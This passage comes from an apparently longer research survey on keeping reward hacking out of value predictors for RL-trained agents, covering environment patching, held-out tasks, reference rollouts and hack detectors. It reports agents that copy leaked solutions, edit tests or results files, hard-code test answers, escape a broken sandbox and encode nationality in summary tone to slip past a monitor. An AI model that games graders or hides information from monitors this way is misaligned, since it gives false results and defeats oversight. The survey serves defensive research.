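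Freeze RM also exploited the flaw in Tomato Watering, but comparing it with MCVL there is unfair. MCVL succeeded only because its simulation had access to the true state of the tomatoes, and Freeze RM uses no simulation. In one seed of a running task, the agent drove the frozen model's predicted return far above any achievable return while the agent's real performance collapsed.

#### How much clean data it needs

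In Box Moving, MCVL without any clean data did no better than the ordinary learner. Some seeds avoided the exploit after as few as 100 training steps in the Safe variant, and all of them did after 300, though most had not yet learned the best policy there. The clean data only had to establish which outcomes were good. If this holds for larger systems, developers could build a small patched copy and do the rest of the training in the original environment, provided they have a screening rule as good as this one. The screening made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

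The main limit is that MCVL does not screen out the exploitation of flaws already in the clean data. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the agent learned to circle and collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. The bonuses were part of the normal reward, so a reward model would learn to assign value to them during the clean phase, and MCVL would then admit experience that exploits them. The screening also became less reliable as the full environment differed more from the Safe variant.

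### Patching environments for language-model agents

Unlike a gridworld, which has one deliberate flaw, environments for coding and office agents have many, often left over from how developers built the tasks. *Maco-RL* removed several leaks, including one that let an agent use a Git command to retrieve the published fix for a bug in the web framework Django, and another that let an agent copy a finished implementation out of a build folder. It also restored the original test files before grading, so an agent gains nothing by editing a test.

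These repairs did not cover the language model that graded the office tasks. At training step 93, one episode earned full reward even though the system had rejected 90 malformed tool calls in 144 turns. Two steps later, every office episode contained such errors and the reward collapsed. The developers returned to an earlier checkpoint and deducted 0.1 for each malformed call, but the reward began to fail again at step 146. They then shortened the episodes, and it collapsed at step 187. Training stayed stable, up to step 270, only after they made the first malformed call end the episode with no reward. A predictor fitted before this last repair would have learned from episodes in which malformed calls earned high rewards.

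*Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes similar repairs for Occamy-1.0, a model trained for office work. Agents had found answers in public repositories such as Hugging Face and in grading files that were in the workspace too early. The team now adds the grading files only after the agent's process has ended, and it checks what agents retrieve from outside.

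Some of the Accio Team's tasks were impossible, for example because they required an image-understanding service that the agent could not reach, and the grader sometimes rewarded a plausible made-up answer. To prevent this, the team runs a reference solution through the agent's interface to show that the task is possible, then runs deliberately bad attempts to check that they score lower. The team also found that selecting training tasks by pass rate can favour exploits. One impossible task had a pass rate above zero because agents bypassed the broken tool and read the database behind it. Choosing tasks for the patched copy this way can therefore bring flaws back into it.

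The latest audit of 4,352 episodes confirmed four exploits, all on the same task. That is only about 0.1% of episodes, but a high share of the setup actions in that task could still come from episodes with exploits.

Some patches fail without anyone noticing. *Avalon-M1* describes an agent that had to write a database server in Rust and submitted a Rust program that started a Python server. An isolation layer should have prevented this, but it had never worked in that setup, and the grader had silently fallen back to running programs with full access. The developers now assume that agents can change anything inside the sandbox, and they keep reference answers outside it. Over the run they merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories, and 60 environments had leaked the reference answer in some form.

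A patch also needs testing. Lu and colleagues had a language model write each patch and deployed it only if it passed three checks:

- The task description, function signatures and existing tests are intact.
- Every exploit that triggered the repair now fails when replayed.
- The reference solution and earlier honest solutions still pass.

The second and third checks protect against false alarms. If a detector mistakes an honest solution for an exploit, a patch would have to make that solution fail while equivalent solutions pass to satisfy both. In the experiments, false alarms triggered 448 repair attempts, and the checks rejected all of them.

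The method leaves the reward of the triggering episode unchanged so that the agent has no reason to hide its cheating. That is reasonable for training the agent, but the unchanged reward would be a false label for a value predictor. Developers would have to drop such episodes or regrade them in the patched environment. The replay in the second check already provides the correct result, since the exploit has to fail there.

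### Why flaws that nobody has found remain

Researchers who test patched environments usually know every flaw because they planted them. In *Shallow Beliefs*, for instance, Jose and Stastny (2026) used a coding environment with known loopholes, then closed all of them in a second version to train models that don't reward hack. Nobody has a complete list of flaws for a real environment, and the number developers find depends on how hard they look.

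In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write patches that pass a task's tests without behaving like the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of 49 coding tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28 or 29 in each of three runs, and on 35 different tasks across the three runs, so repeating the attack with the same model found new weaknesses. Not every deviation from the correct fix matters, though, and in only about a fifth of the tasks did the tests accept a patch that deviated on an input mentioned in the task description.

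Large repair efforts also leave flaws behind. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, spent 404 engineer-hours fixing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks sampled from the new version, and 23 accepted a wrong patch. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, hardening the environments cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without a significant change in how often agents solved the tasks. The predictor would still learn from the remaining 0.8% as if those episodes were honest.

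One solution is to have an agent search for flaws before training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a "hack agent" that probes environments after the developers have cleaned them. The developers use its findings to improve the cleanup and then run it again. This should find the flaws that the hack agent can exploit, but the agent in training may learn to exploit others.

Lu and colleagues tested how many flaws a search before training can miss. They gave 256 coding environments eight types of flaw and trained a small model in them for 160 steps. Without any defence, the model exploited the flaws in 36.9% of episodes. When they ran the repair process only once, before training, it fixed nine environments because the starting model was too weak to reveal the other flaws, and the exploit rate was 37.2%. When they repaired environments throughout training and copied each fix to similar environments,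 the rate fell to 0.06%.

Copying the fixes mattered as much as the timing. Repairing the environments once before training and copying the fixes to similar ones covered 192 of the 256, and the agent exploited a flaw in only 0.05% of episodes. The 64 unpatched environments accounted for 14 of the 19 remaining exploits. The agent seems to have rarely learned to cheat when three quarters of its environments did not reward cheating. This is more encouraging than the displacement in *Avalon-M1*, but the environments came in families that shared a flaw, so one fix could cover many. Real environments are less uniform, and an agent that trains for longer has more time to find the remaining flaws.

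Flaws in the tests are harder to find because the agent doesn't have to touch anything forbidden. In one task, the only two test inputs were 3 and 7, and the correct answer to both was 1. The agent learned to return 1 for every number that is one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. Isolating the grader fixed none of the 32 environments of this type. A more effective method generated new inputs, compared the answers of several solutions that had passed, and wrote new tests when the answers differed. The exploit rate fell from 22.3% to 2.1%. If all the solutions make the same mistake, their answers agree, and only a separate check of the shared answer against the task description can reveal the problem.

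Repairs can also make the labels for honest work too low. Rajan found that 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model failed on the correct solution. In the programming example, adding such tests would increase the lead that a missed exploit already has over thorough tests. Running each new test on the correct solution first would catch these errors, but many environments don't include a correct solution.

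## Fitting on held-out tasks

Patching takes work on every environment. Developers can instead separate the data without changing the environments, by setting aside some tasks that the agent never trains on. The agent still attempts these tasks, and the rewards become the predictor's labels, but the agent's weights aren't updated. The predictor then scores the agent on the agent's training tasks.

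A fixed split sets aside tasks that the agent could have trained on. Cross-fitting, a technique from statistics, avoids this. Developers divide the tasks into two folds, A and B, and fit one predictor on each. The predictor from A scores the agent's work on B, and the predictor from B scores its work on A. The agent can train on every task, and no predictor scores a task from its own fitting data. But the agent has trained on the tasks used to fit the predictors, so any exploit it learned on them also appears in the fitting data.

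### Predictors that memorize outcomes

Every step of an episode gets the same label, so a large model can reduce its training error by recognizing the episode and recalling how it ended. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, had this problem with AlphaGo's value network. When they trained it on complete human games, in which successive positions differ by one stone but share a result, its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. When they instead trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the program played against itself, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

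Modern models memorize too. *Command A* (2025), a report on a large language model, describes reward models whose performance collapsed on a second pass through the same training data. *WCM* (2026), a paper on robot control, suggests that such memorization can harm the agent. A policy trained with an ordinary value estimate first improved in unfamiliar situations and then got worse. A policy trained with the estimate set to zero everywhere did better in unfamiliar situations at a similar level of performance in familiar ones.

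Memorization is a particular problem for MONA. If a predictor has memorized the episode it is scoring, its score for each step is the reward that followed. This recreates ordinary reinforcement learning, the last item on the list by Farquhar and colleagues. A predictor that was not trained on the episode has to base its score on what usually follows such a step.

In *PAVE*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested cross-fitting on simulated robots. They divided the recorded episodes into two halves, fitted a value predictor on each, and used each predictor to pick out the better actions in the other half. On separate test episodes, the average prediction error was 0.048, compared with 0.054 for a single predictor that labelled its own training data. On one benchmark, the resulting robot policies succeeded 87.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for policies trained using the single predictor.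 But the two predictors together had received twice as much training as the single one. With equal total training, cross-fitting reached only 84.1%, so there is little evidence that the separation itself improved the policies.

### Exploits tied to one task

That experiment split the data into folds by episode, so the same task can appear in both. This split prevents a predictor from recalling the episode it scores, but it doesn't protect against a leaked answer, because other attempts at the same task contain the same leak. To deal with exploits, developers have to split by task. They also have to keep near-copies of a task in the same fold, as Zhao and colleagues did with related episodes. Otherwise, two tasks from the same software project could put the same leak in both folds.

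Suppose that one of 100 coding tasks has its reference solution in the build folder, and the agent finds and copies it. A predictor fitted on all 100 tasks can learn that opening the build folder in this task is worth 1. A predictor fitted only on other tasks, where the build folders contain nothing useful, gives the step little value. The agent still earns the measured reward when it submits the copied solution, but it gets no foresight reward for finding it.

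This protection weakens as the leak becomes more common. If 40 of the 100 build folders contain a solution, a predictor fitted on any large group of these tasks will learn to associate opening build folders with success, and it will reward the agent for doing so even in tasks the predictor wasn't fitted on.

### Flaws that tasks share

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an automated auditor to find 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and those that affected every task did the most damage. On nine of the ten benchmarks, simple exploits earned nearly full marks without solving any tasks, usually because the agent could interfere with the grader or with the output it relied on.

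In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models to find shortcuts in 1,968 command-line tasks. The models could pass 323 of them (16%) without doing the work, and similar exploits recurred in different tasks. The GPU programming tasks in KernelBench all use the same grading code, so one flaw in how it measures speed affects all of them.

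A split therefore almost completely removes a flaw in a single task but doesn't remove a flaw in a grader that all the tasks share. Many flaws in real training sets probably fall between these extremes, because developers combine tasks from several sources with different graders.

The programming example shows what happens in between. Let $f$ be the share of held-out tasks that have the flaw. Where the grader trusts the results file, leaving it open earns an average label of 0.86. Suppose that the agent works honestly in the other tasks, where it passes 30% of the time. The label over all held-out tasks is then

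$$0.86f + 0.30(1-f) = 0.30 + 0.56f,$$

which exceeds the 0.60 for thorough tests once $f$ is above about 54%. Weak tests earn 0.90 where the grader relies on them. If the other tasks have hidden tests that catch every wrong program, weak tests earn 0.30 there. Their label is $0.30 + 0.60f$, so they outrank thorough tests once $f$ passes 50%.

| Share of held-out tasks with the flaw | Thorough tests | Results file left open | Weak tests |
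|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The limit for the open file rises to about 68% if the agent also edits the file in tasks where this achieves nothing, because those attempts fail and the label there drops to 0.06.

Keeping the share of flawed held-out tasks below these limits does not guarantee that the predictor won't learn the hack, because the calculation assumes that it gives an action the same value in every task. A language model can read the task, so if the files or instructions show which grader will run, the predictor can learn a value of 0.86 for tasks with the flaw and 0.30 for the rest. Even a modest number of flawed held-out tasks could then teach it to reward the agent for leaving the file open wherever doing so raises the score.

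A random split gives the held-out tasks the same share of flaws as the training tasks, on average, so it offers no protection against common flaws. By chance, the held-out tasks can also have a larger share. Suppose that 40% of a large pool of tasks have the open-file flaw. A predictor fitted on the whole pool would rank thorough tests higher, since the label for the open file would be 0.52. But if developers hold out 20 tasks at random, there is about a 13% chance that 11 or more have the flaw, which is enough to reverse the ranking. With 200 held-out tasks, this would almost never happen.

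### Habits that carry over to new tasks

The agent produces the held-out episodes, so they reflect any habits it learned in training. With cross-fitting, this can create a loop. The agent discovers a shared flaw in fold A, and the predictor trained on A learns that the setup action leads to reward. That predictor then rewards the setup action in fold B, so the agent exploits the flaw more often there, and the other predictor learns from those episodes.

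Even an exploit that looks specific to one task can lead to a general habit. *SimHack* estimated how much rewarding a hack on one programming problem increased hacking on others. One of the problems with the largest estimated effects was about counting the ways to colour a grid. In the paper's example, the model stored the answers for three grid sizes and returned zero for all others. Those three answers are useless in any other problem, but the model can use the same method there.

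Such habits can also spread to quite different tasks. Khalifa and colleagues found that models trained on their arithmetic puzzle cheated more on ordinary Python exercises. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game a coding reward raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised its code-gaming rate from 4.2% to 28.3%.

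How far a habit spreads seems to depend a lot on the harness, the code and instructions that present a task and collect the answer. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) took a model that had learned to cheat on the arithmetic puzzle, where it had to return a solution file and a test file, and gave it LeetCode programming problems in nearly the same format. It cheated 39.6% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the model they had started from. Its most common cheat was hard-coding the answers to the visible tests, which it could not have practised on the puzzle.

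They then tried five formats that differed more from the original. In four of them, the model's cheating rate was within roughly two percentage points of the starting model's. In the fifth, where the model could see the tests but not edit them, it hard-coded answers 40.6% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the starting model.

This is a reason to choose held-out tasks that differ in harness as well as content, because an agent that cheats less on them produces more honest episodes for the predictor. The fifth format suggests, though, that a new harness may not help if it still shows the agent the tests.

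### Tasks with grading that developers can check

Developers can pick held-out tasks where they have good reason to trust the grader, such as formal proofs that a computer checks line by line or easy problems that a person can review quickly. If none of the held-out tasks has the flaw, the open file and weak tests both get a label of 0.30, no matter how common the flaw is in training. Developers can also audit a few dozen tasks much more thoroughly than a whole training set.

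The drawback is that the predictor may learn less about the tasks that matter. Ward and colleagues measured this drawback for an agent. As a baseline, they trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, only on what they call an anchor environment, a separate set of LeetCode problems that don't allow hacks. It did not learn to cheat, but it improved only slightly on the flawed puzzle. Their main method trains on both the puzzle and the anchor problems, and confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a removable part of the network. It raised the share of puzzles solved by about 16 percentage points.

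The anchor-only model did much better on tasks closer to its training. It solved 75.1% of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, compared with 60.5% for the starting model, and beat every method that had trained on the puzzle. Training on clean programming problems seems to have helped it a good deal with other programming problems but little with arithmetic puzzles.

This makes held-out tasks hard to choose, because tasks similar enough to the training tasks to be useful are likely to come from the same sources and use the same graders. In a separate set of toy environments, Ward and colleagues had trouble designing clean versions that were meaningfully different from the originals but similar enough for skills to carry over.

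Their experiments are about agents, and a value predictor could transfer better because it only has to recognize a useful step, not carry it out. But a predictor may learn nothing about preparation from easy tasks. Suppose that on easy programming tasks the agent writes a correct program 95% of the time however it starts. If the grading is perfect, the label is 0.95 whether the agent starts with thorough tests, weak tests or an open results file. These labels are correct but identical, so on hard tasks the predictor's small errors would determine which start it scores highest. Held-out tasks need to be hard enough for good preparation to matter, which often makes them harder to check.

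Holding out the easy tasks may also encourage the agent to hack. In the *SimHack* experiments, training on easy problems first led to widespread hacking sooner than many other orders did. *SimHack* suggests that this is because the hard problems then come together at the end, when hacks compete with few honest solutions. An agent trained only on hard tasks could face the same conditions from the start. A fixed split that reserves some easy and some hard tasks would reduce this risk, but only if developers can check the grading of the hard ones.

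## Rollouts from a trusted reference policy

Held-out tasks give little protection against the agent's habits, because the agent still produces every episode. Another way to separate the data is to let the agent take one action and have a frozen, trusted reference policy complete the episode. The final reward becomes the label for the agent's action. The reference policy might be a different model or a copy of the agent saved before it discovered any exploits.

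### What the labels measure

Developers run the agent to some point in an episode, let it take its next action, and then hand over to the reference policy. They repeat this from many points and train the predictor on the results. Each label requires an extra continuation, and the environment must allow copying so that the continuation doesn't interfere with the agent's own episode.

With enough data, the predictor learns

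$$Q^{\text{ref}}(s_i,a_i) = r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big].$$

This has the same form as the ordinary reinforcement learning objective, but the reference policy chooses every action after $a_i$. Labels from the agent's own episodes estimate the value of $a_i$ if the agent continues. The difference between the two values includes the effects of every exploit that only the agent would complete and every skill that only the agent has.

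*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) used this idea before there were language-model agents, for tasks such as tagging each word in a sentence with its part of speech. It separates the "roll-in", which produces the situation, from the "roll-out", which completes the episode. The agent should do the roll-in, because the paper proves that if the reference policy does both, the learner can make almost no errors on its training data and still perform far worse than the reference policy. The reference policy doesn't make the learner's mistakes, so the data has no examples of what to do after them.

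### The programming example with a reference policy

Suppose the reference policy is as good at honest programming as the agent, but edits an open results file only 5% of the time. The label for leaving the file open is then $0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.3 = 0.335$.

| First action | Label if the agent continues | Label if the reference policy continues | Correct programs after honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
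| Thorough tests | 0.60 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Results file left open | 0.86 | 0.335 | 30% |
| Weak tests | 0.90 | 0.90 | 30% |

The open file now ranks well below thorough tests, and the remaining 5% of exploits adds only 0.035 to its label. The label for weak tests doesn't change, because they also accept the reference policy's honest mistakes.

The reference policy's 5% exploit share depends on what the agent leaves behind. The open file gets a higher label than thorough tests when that share passes 43%. If the agent also left a script in the folder that writes "all tests passed" to the results file, an unsuspecting reference policy might run it half of the time, and the label would be 0.65. Farquhar and colleagues warn about this kind of nudging when an overseer finishes the task.

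The labels also depend on when the reference policy takes over. If the agent leaves the file open and edits it before the handover, the exploit is already complete and the label for the edit is 1. The reference policy removes the credit for the setup action but not for the exploit. An agent trained on these labels has no reason to leave the file open, but it will learn to edit the file if it happens to be open.

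### The policy improvement theorem

A reference policy does not limit the agent to its own level of performance. Let $V^{\text{ref}}(s)$ be the reward that the reference policy expects when it acts from situation $s$ onwards. This is an average of $Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a)$ over the actions it might take, so the best action must be at least as good:

$$\max_a Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a) \ge V^{\text{ref}}(s).$$

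Taking the best action once and then handing over to the reference policy therefore cannot lower the expected reward. The same argument applies at every later step, so an agent that always picks the action with the highest $Q^{\text{ref}}$ gets at least as much expected reward as the reference policy from every situation, a result known as the policy improvement theorem.

Farquhar and colleagues apply it to MONA. If an action's approval is the value of the next situation under an expert policy, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. They describe this as one step of improvement over the expert, whereas perfect imitation gives none. This is the main argument for reference rollouts, because developers can start from a mediocre policy they trust and end up with a better one.

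However, the theorem applies to whatever reward the labels contain, which here is measured reward. Suppose the reference policy writes thorough tests in 90% of episodes and weak tests in the other 10%. It passes in $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 63\%$ of episodes, and 57% of its programs are correct. An agent that follows the labels always writes weak tests. It passes 90% of the time, as the theorem guarantees, but only 30% of its programs are correct. The agent learned to prefer weak tests from the reference policy's occasional use of them, even though the reference policy had no such preference.

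The theorem gives the intended result when the values come from the right reward. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues computed the best policy for a reward that gives 1 for the first box in the hole and deducts 1 for each further box. They then used that policy's values as approval, and the myopic agent learned to push in one box. But this required writing down the intended reward, which is rarely possible for real tasks.

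### The loan application experiment

The best evidence on reference rollouts comes from the loan task of Farquhar and colleagues. The agent summarizes an application without the applicant's nationality, then makes the loan decision from the summary alone.

They generated each application from random values for age, income, gender, education and occupation, and set expenses to income plus or minus noise. They marked an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped a random 30% of the marks. Finally, they made every applicant marked "accept" Welsh and every applicant marked "reject" English. A decision earns 1 if it matches the mark and −1 otherwise, so a policy that always judges cash flow correctly earns $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ on average. Earning a higher average requires information about nationality.

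The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash. A frozen copy of the same model monitored the summaries and deducted up to 1 point for references to nationality. It almost never deducted anything, and the average penalty stayed below 0.002 under both ordinary training and MONA. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the agent earned points for mentioning nationality. Ordinary training still produced agents that hid nationality in the tone of their summaries. The researchers suspect that the model avoided the subject even before training.

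Changing the nationality in each application, while keeping everything else the same, including the correct answer, sharply reduced the reward of the agents from ordinary training but did not change that of the MONA agents. This showed that the ordinary agents' decisions depended on nationality. One pair of summaries shows how the agent passed the information on. The applicant was a teacher who earned 61,468 dollars and spent 61,113. The agent described her debt-to-income ratio as very low when the application listed her as Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when it listed her as English.

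In these runs, the monitor gave the approval for the MONA agent's summary. The researchers then replaced the monitor's approval with the reward from a rollout, in which a frozen model read the summary and made the loan decision. The agent still optimized one step at a time and could not gain from its own later decision, but it quickly learned to write negative summaries for English applicants. Changing the nationality again changed the decisions.

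The frozen model could not see the applications and was not trying to discriminate. It rejected applicants whose summaries sounded bad, as an honest loan officer might. The tone of the summary is therefore more like weak tests than an open results file, because the exploit works even when the successor is honest.

The experiment used the rollout rewards directly, without a predictor. A predictor trained on them would learn their average, so it would also rate the slanted summaries highly. The setup favoured the exploit, since nationality predicted the answer perfectly and the agent only had to convey one of two values. A result from one two-step task can't show how often this would happen elsewhere, but it does show that a frozen policy isn't enough to make outcome-based approval safe.

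#### How much coordination the exploit needed

The earlier comparison between the agent and a frozen model that read its summaries helps explain why the rollouts failed. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model earned almost as much as the agent, and by the end it earned about half as much. Rollouts reward the early version of the exploit, which needs no coordination. They don't reward the later version, because the frozen model can't read its hints. Rollouts therefore seem to limit how sophisticated the exploit becomes. But if the agent's reward was close to the maximum of 1 by the end of ordinary training, the frozen model still earned about 0.5 from the agent's summaries, which is more than any decision based on cash flow could earn.

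The MONA agent earned roughly 0.4, and the frozen model, which wrote neutral summaries, again earned about half as much (0.2). The frozen model made the right decision about 60% of the time, compared with 70% for the MONA agent. A predictor fitted on rollouts would therefore undervalue honest summaries, making slanted ones relatively more appealing.

### Rewards that agree only where the reference policy goes

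In each of these failures, the measured reward tracks the intended reward well in episodes that the reference policy would produce alone, but tracks it poorly once the agent chooses some of the actions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation.

They call a measured reward $\tilde R$ an $r$-correlated proxy if its correlation with the intended reward $R$ is $r > 0$ over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimized for the proxy earns less intended reward than the reference policy does:

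$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R),$$

where $J$ is the average reward per step, with later steps discounted. This is narrower than the meaning of "exploit" used so far. An agent that cheats occasionally but still does better work than the reference policy is not reward hacking by this definition.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. The intended reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two are clearly correlated under ordinary human driving. When the researchers optimized average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely, and the cars on the ramps never arrived. The intended reward fell from −2.28 thousand for human-like driving to −57.38 thousand.

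In the programming example, passing the tests is also a good proxy for correctness under the reference policy that writes weak tests 10% of the time. If we treat each episode as a single decision, the correlation between passing and being correct is about 0.88. Always writing weak tests raises the pass rate from 63% to 90% and lowers the share of correct programs from 57% to 30%, so an agent that does this is reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

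#### A guarantee for staying close

The definition leads to a bound on how much intended reward an agent can lose. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give a version that holds for every intended reward with correlation $r$. Let $G$ be the agent's gain in measured reward over the reference policy and $\Delta$ its gain in intended reward, both in standard deviations of the respective reward under the reference policy. Then

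$$\Delta \ge r\,G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}.$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how much the agent and the reference policy differ in how often they visit each situation and take each action there. It is 0 if these frequencies are identical and grows quickly when the agent often does things that the reference policy rarely does.

Suppose $r = 0.8$ and the agent has gained $G = 0.5$ in measured reward. If it stayed close to the reference policy, with $\chi^2 = 0.3$, the bound is about $0.40 - 0.13 = 0.27$, so the intended reward must have risen. If it made the same gain with $\chi^2 = 2$, the bound is about $0.40 - 0.79 = -0.39$, and the agent may have done worse than the reference policy. In the programming example, always choosing an action that the reference policy takes 10% of the time gives $\chi^2 = 9$ and a bound of about −0.9, while the actual loss is about 0.55.

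Laidlaw and colleagues train agents on measured reward minus a penalty based on $\chi^2$. In the traffic simulator, this raised the intended reward to −1.15, better than human-like driving and not far from the −0.93 of an agent trained on the intended reward. Penalizing differences in how the agent chooses actions, as developers commonly do for chatbots, worked less well in the longer tasks. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The penalty can also block real improvements. In several gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues often found no penalty strength that stopped the exploit without also ruling out the best policy.

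The same concern applies to reference rollouts. Each label describes one departure from the reference policy, after which the reference policy takes over. The trained agent departs at every step, so even departures that each look small can lead it into situations the reference policy would never reach.

#### Actions the reference policy never takes

The bound gives no guarantee for an agent that does something the reference policy never does. If the reference policy always writes thorough tests, every program that passes is correct and the correlation is 1. The label for weak tests is still 0.90, because the agent writes them and the reference policy only continues from there. The correlation doesn't help here because it covers only situations that occur when the reference policy acts from the start, while the rollouts begin with the agent's action.

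Liu and colleagues train the agent against the worst intended reward consistent with the correlation. Nothing constrains this worst case for actions the reference policy never takes, so it can be arbitrarily bad, and the agent should avoid those actions entirely. In practice, a neural network has to estimate how unusual each action is. In the original implementation by Laidlaw and colleagues, this network received too few updates, and the agent still visited places that the reference policy never did. Training the network more thoroughly greatly reduced those visits.

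Across traffic, pandemic, insulin, gridworld and chatbot tasks, the robust agents had better worst-case rewards than agents trained with the earlier penalty. But the researchers excluded episodes in which an agent visited something the reference policy never had from the worst-case score, and reported their frequency separately. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about situations in which correlation gives no protection. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the network found no such visits, though the researchers say it may have missed rare ones. They leave better detection methods to future work.

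Developers could add a similar penalty to a foresight reward by deducting more for actions the reference policy is unlikely to take. That would lower the score for weak tests if the reference policy rarely writes them, but it would also lower the score for an unfamiliar strategy that works, such as AlphaGo's move 37. The agent would then lose much of what the predictor was supposed to add to MONA.

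### Strategies the reference policy cannot finish

A reference policy also undervalues honest plans that are too difficult for it. Suppose the agent can redesign a module before writing any tests, and would then produce a correct program 75% of the time. If the reference policy takes over after the redesign and succeeds only 20% of the time, the redesign is labeled 0.20. The agent then learns to prefer writing thorough tests, labeled 0.60, even though the redesign was the better plan for it.

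Some researchers treat this dependence as an error in the labels. *SCAN* (2025), a paper on automatic labels for reasoning steps, notes that these labels measure whether the model completing the solution can reach the right answer, rather than whether the step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) makes the same objection and trains a model to correct the labels using its own confidence. For a predictor that has to ignore exploits, this dependence is the reason to use rollouts, so the aim is to choose a suitable reference policy rather than to remove its influence.

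*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) studied that choice for mathematical reasoning. It rewards a step by how much the step changes the chance that a separate "prover" policy solves the problem. Using the agent itself as the prover adds nothing, because the update is the same as training on the final reward. A very weak prover fails from almost any point in a solution, so every step scores near zero. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any point, so its success rate doesn't distinguish a useful step from one that only restates the question.

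In between, the method worked well. Training with these step rewards in addition to the final reward needed five to six times fewer samples than training on the final reward alone, and accuracy rose by more than 6%. Good provers included policies weaker than the agent, which is encouraging because a weaker or older model is often easier to trust. However, a program could check the answers to the math problems against the solutions, so the experiments did not test whether the prover would pass exploits on.

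A strong reference policy has a further disadvantage when the grader is flawed. Suppose it writes a correct program 95% of the time from any start, but edits the results file in 5% of episodes when that file is open. The start with thorough tests gets a label of 0.95, and the start with the open file gets $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.9525$. Because the policy is equally likely to write a correct program from either start, the rare exploit alone determines the ranking.

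How developers combine the results of several continuations also matters. *SCAN* describes a common rule that marks a step as correct if any sampled continuation succeeds. If an action can succeed only through an exploit that the reference policy uses 5% of the time, this rule marks the action as correct 34% of the time with eight continuations and 56% of the time with sixteen. Averaging the rewards instead gives the action a label of 0.05 on average, which is harmless.

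#### Mixing in the agent, or updating the reference policy

Chang and colleagues prove that when the reference policy is not optimal, a learner trained only on its roll-outs can end up with a policy that changing a single decision would greatly improve. In their counterexample, the learner chooses between two branches. The reference policy does badly on both and slightly worse on the second, so the learner takes the first, even though its own next move on the second would have led to a much better result.

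Their solution is to let the reference policy finish some episodes and the learner finish the rest, chosen at random. The learner can then discover its own strengths, and in their experiments it clearly outperformed weak reference policies. In the programming example, though, this puts the agent's exploits back into the labels. If the reference policy finishes a share $\beta$ of the episodes, the label for the open file is

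$$0.335\,\beta + 0.86\,(1-\beta).$$

With an equal split it is 0.5975, almost the same as for thorough tests. If the reference policy finishes fewer than about 49.5% of the episodes, the open file ranks higher.

Developers might prefer to replace a weak reference policy with the improved agent from time to time. Repeating the improvement step this way is a standard method for finding the policy with the highest reward, which here means the highest measured reward. The first round gives the agent no reason to leave the file open, but it can teach the agent to edit a file that is already open, because that edit has a label of 1. Once this agent becomes the reference policy, it edits the file whenever it takes over with the file open. The label for leaving the file open then rises from 0.335 to 1, so a single update of the reference policy brings the exploit back.

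## Filtering the data with hack detectors

A reference policy replaces the agent for most of each episode, so its labels don't reflect what the agent can do honestly. With a hack detector, developers can train the predictor on the agent's own episodes from the flawed environment. The detector examines each finished episode, and developers delete or correct what it flags before training. The training data is then mostly honest work by the agent the predictor will score, in the same environment.

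### Kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a rule, such as a check on whether the test file changed. Rules take almost no compute, but they catch only the kinds of cheating that someone anticipated. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on 15 features of the structure of the final code and tests. When the agent could edit the tests, the classifier scored a cheating solution above an honest solution to the same problem 98.8% of the time. When the tests were read-only and the agent could cheat only in its own program, the classifier did no better than chance.

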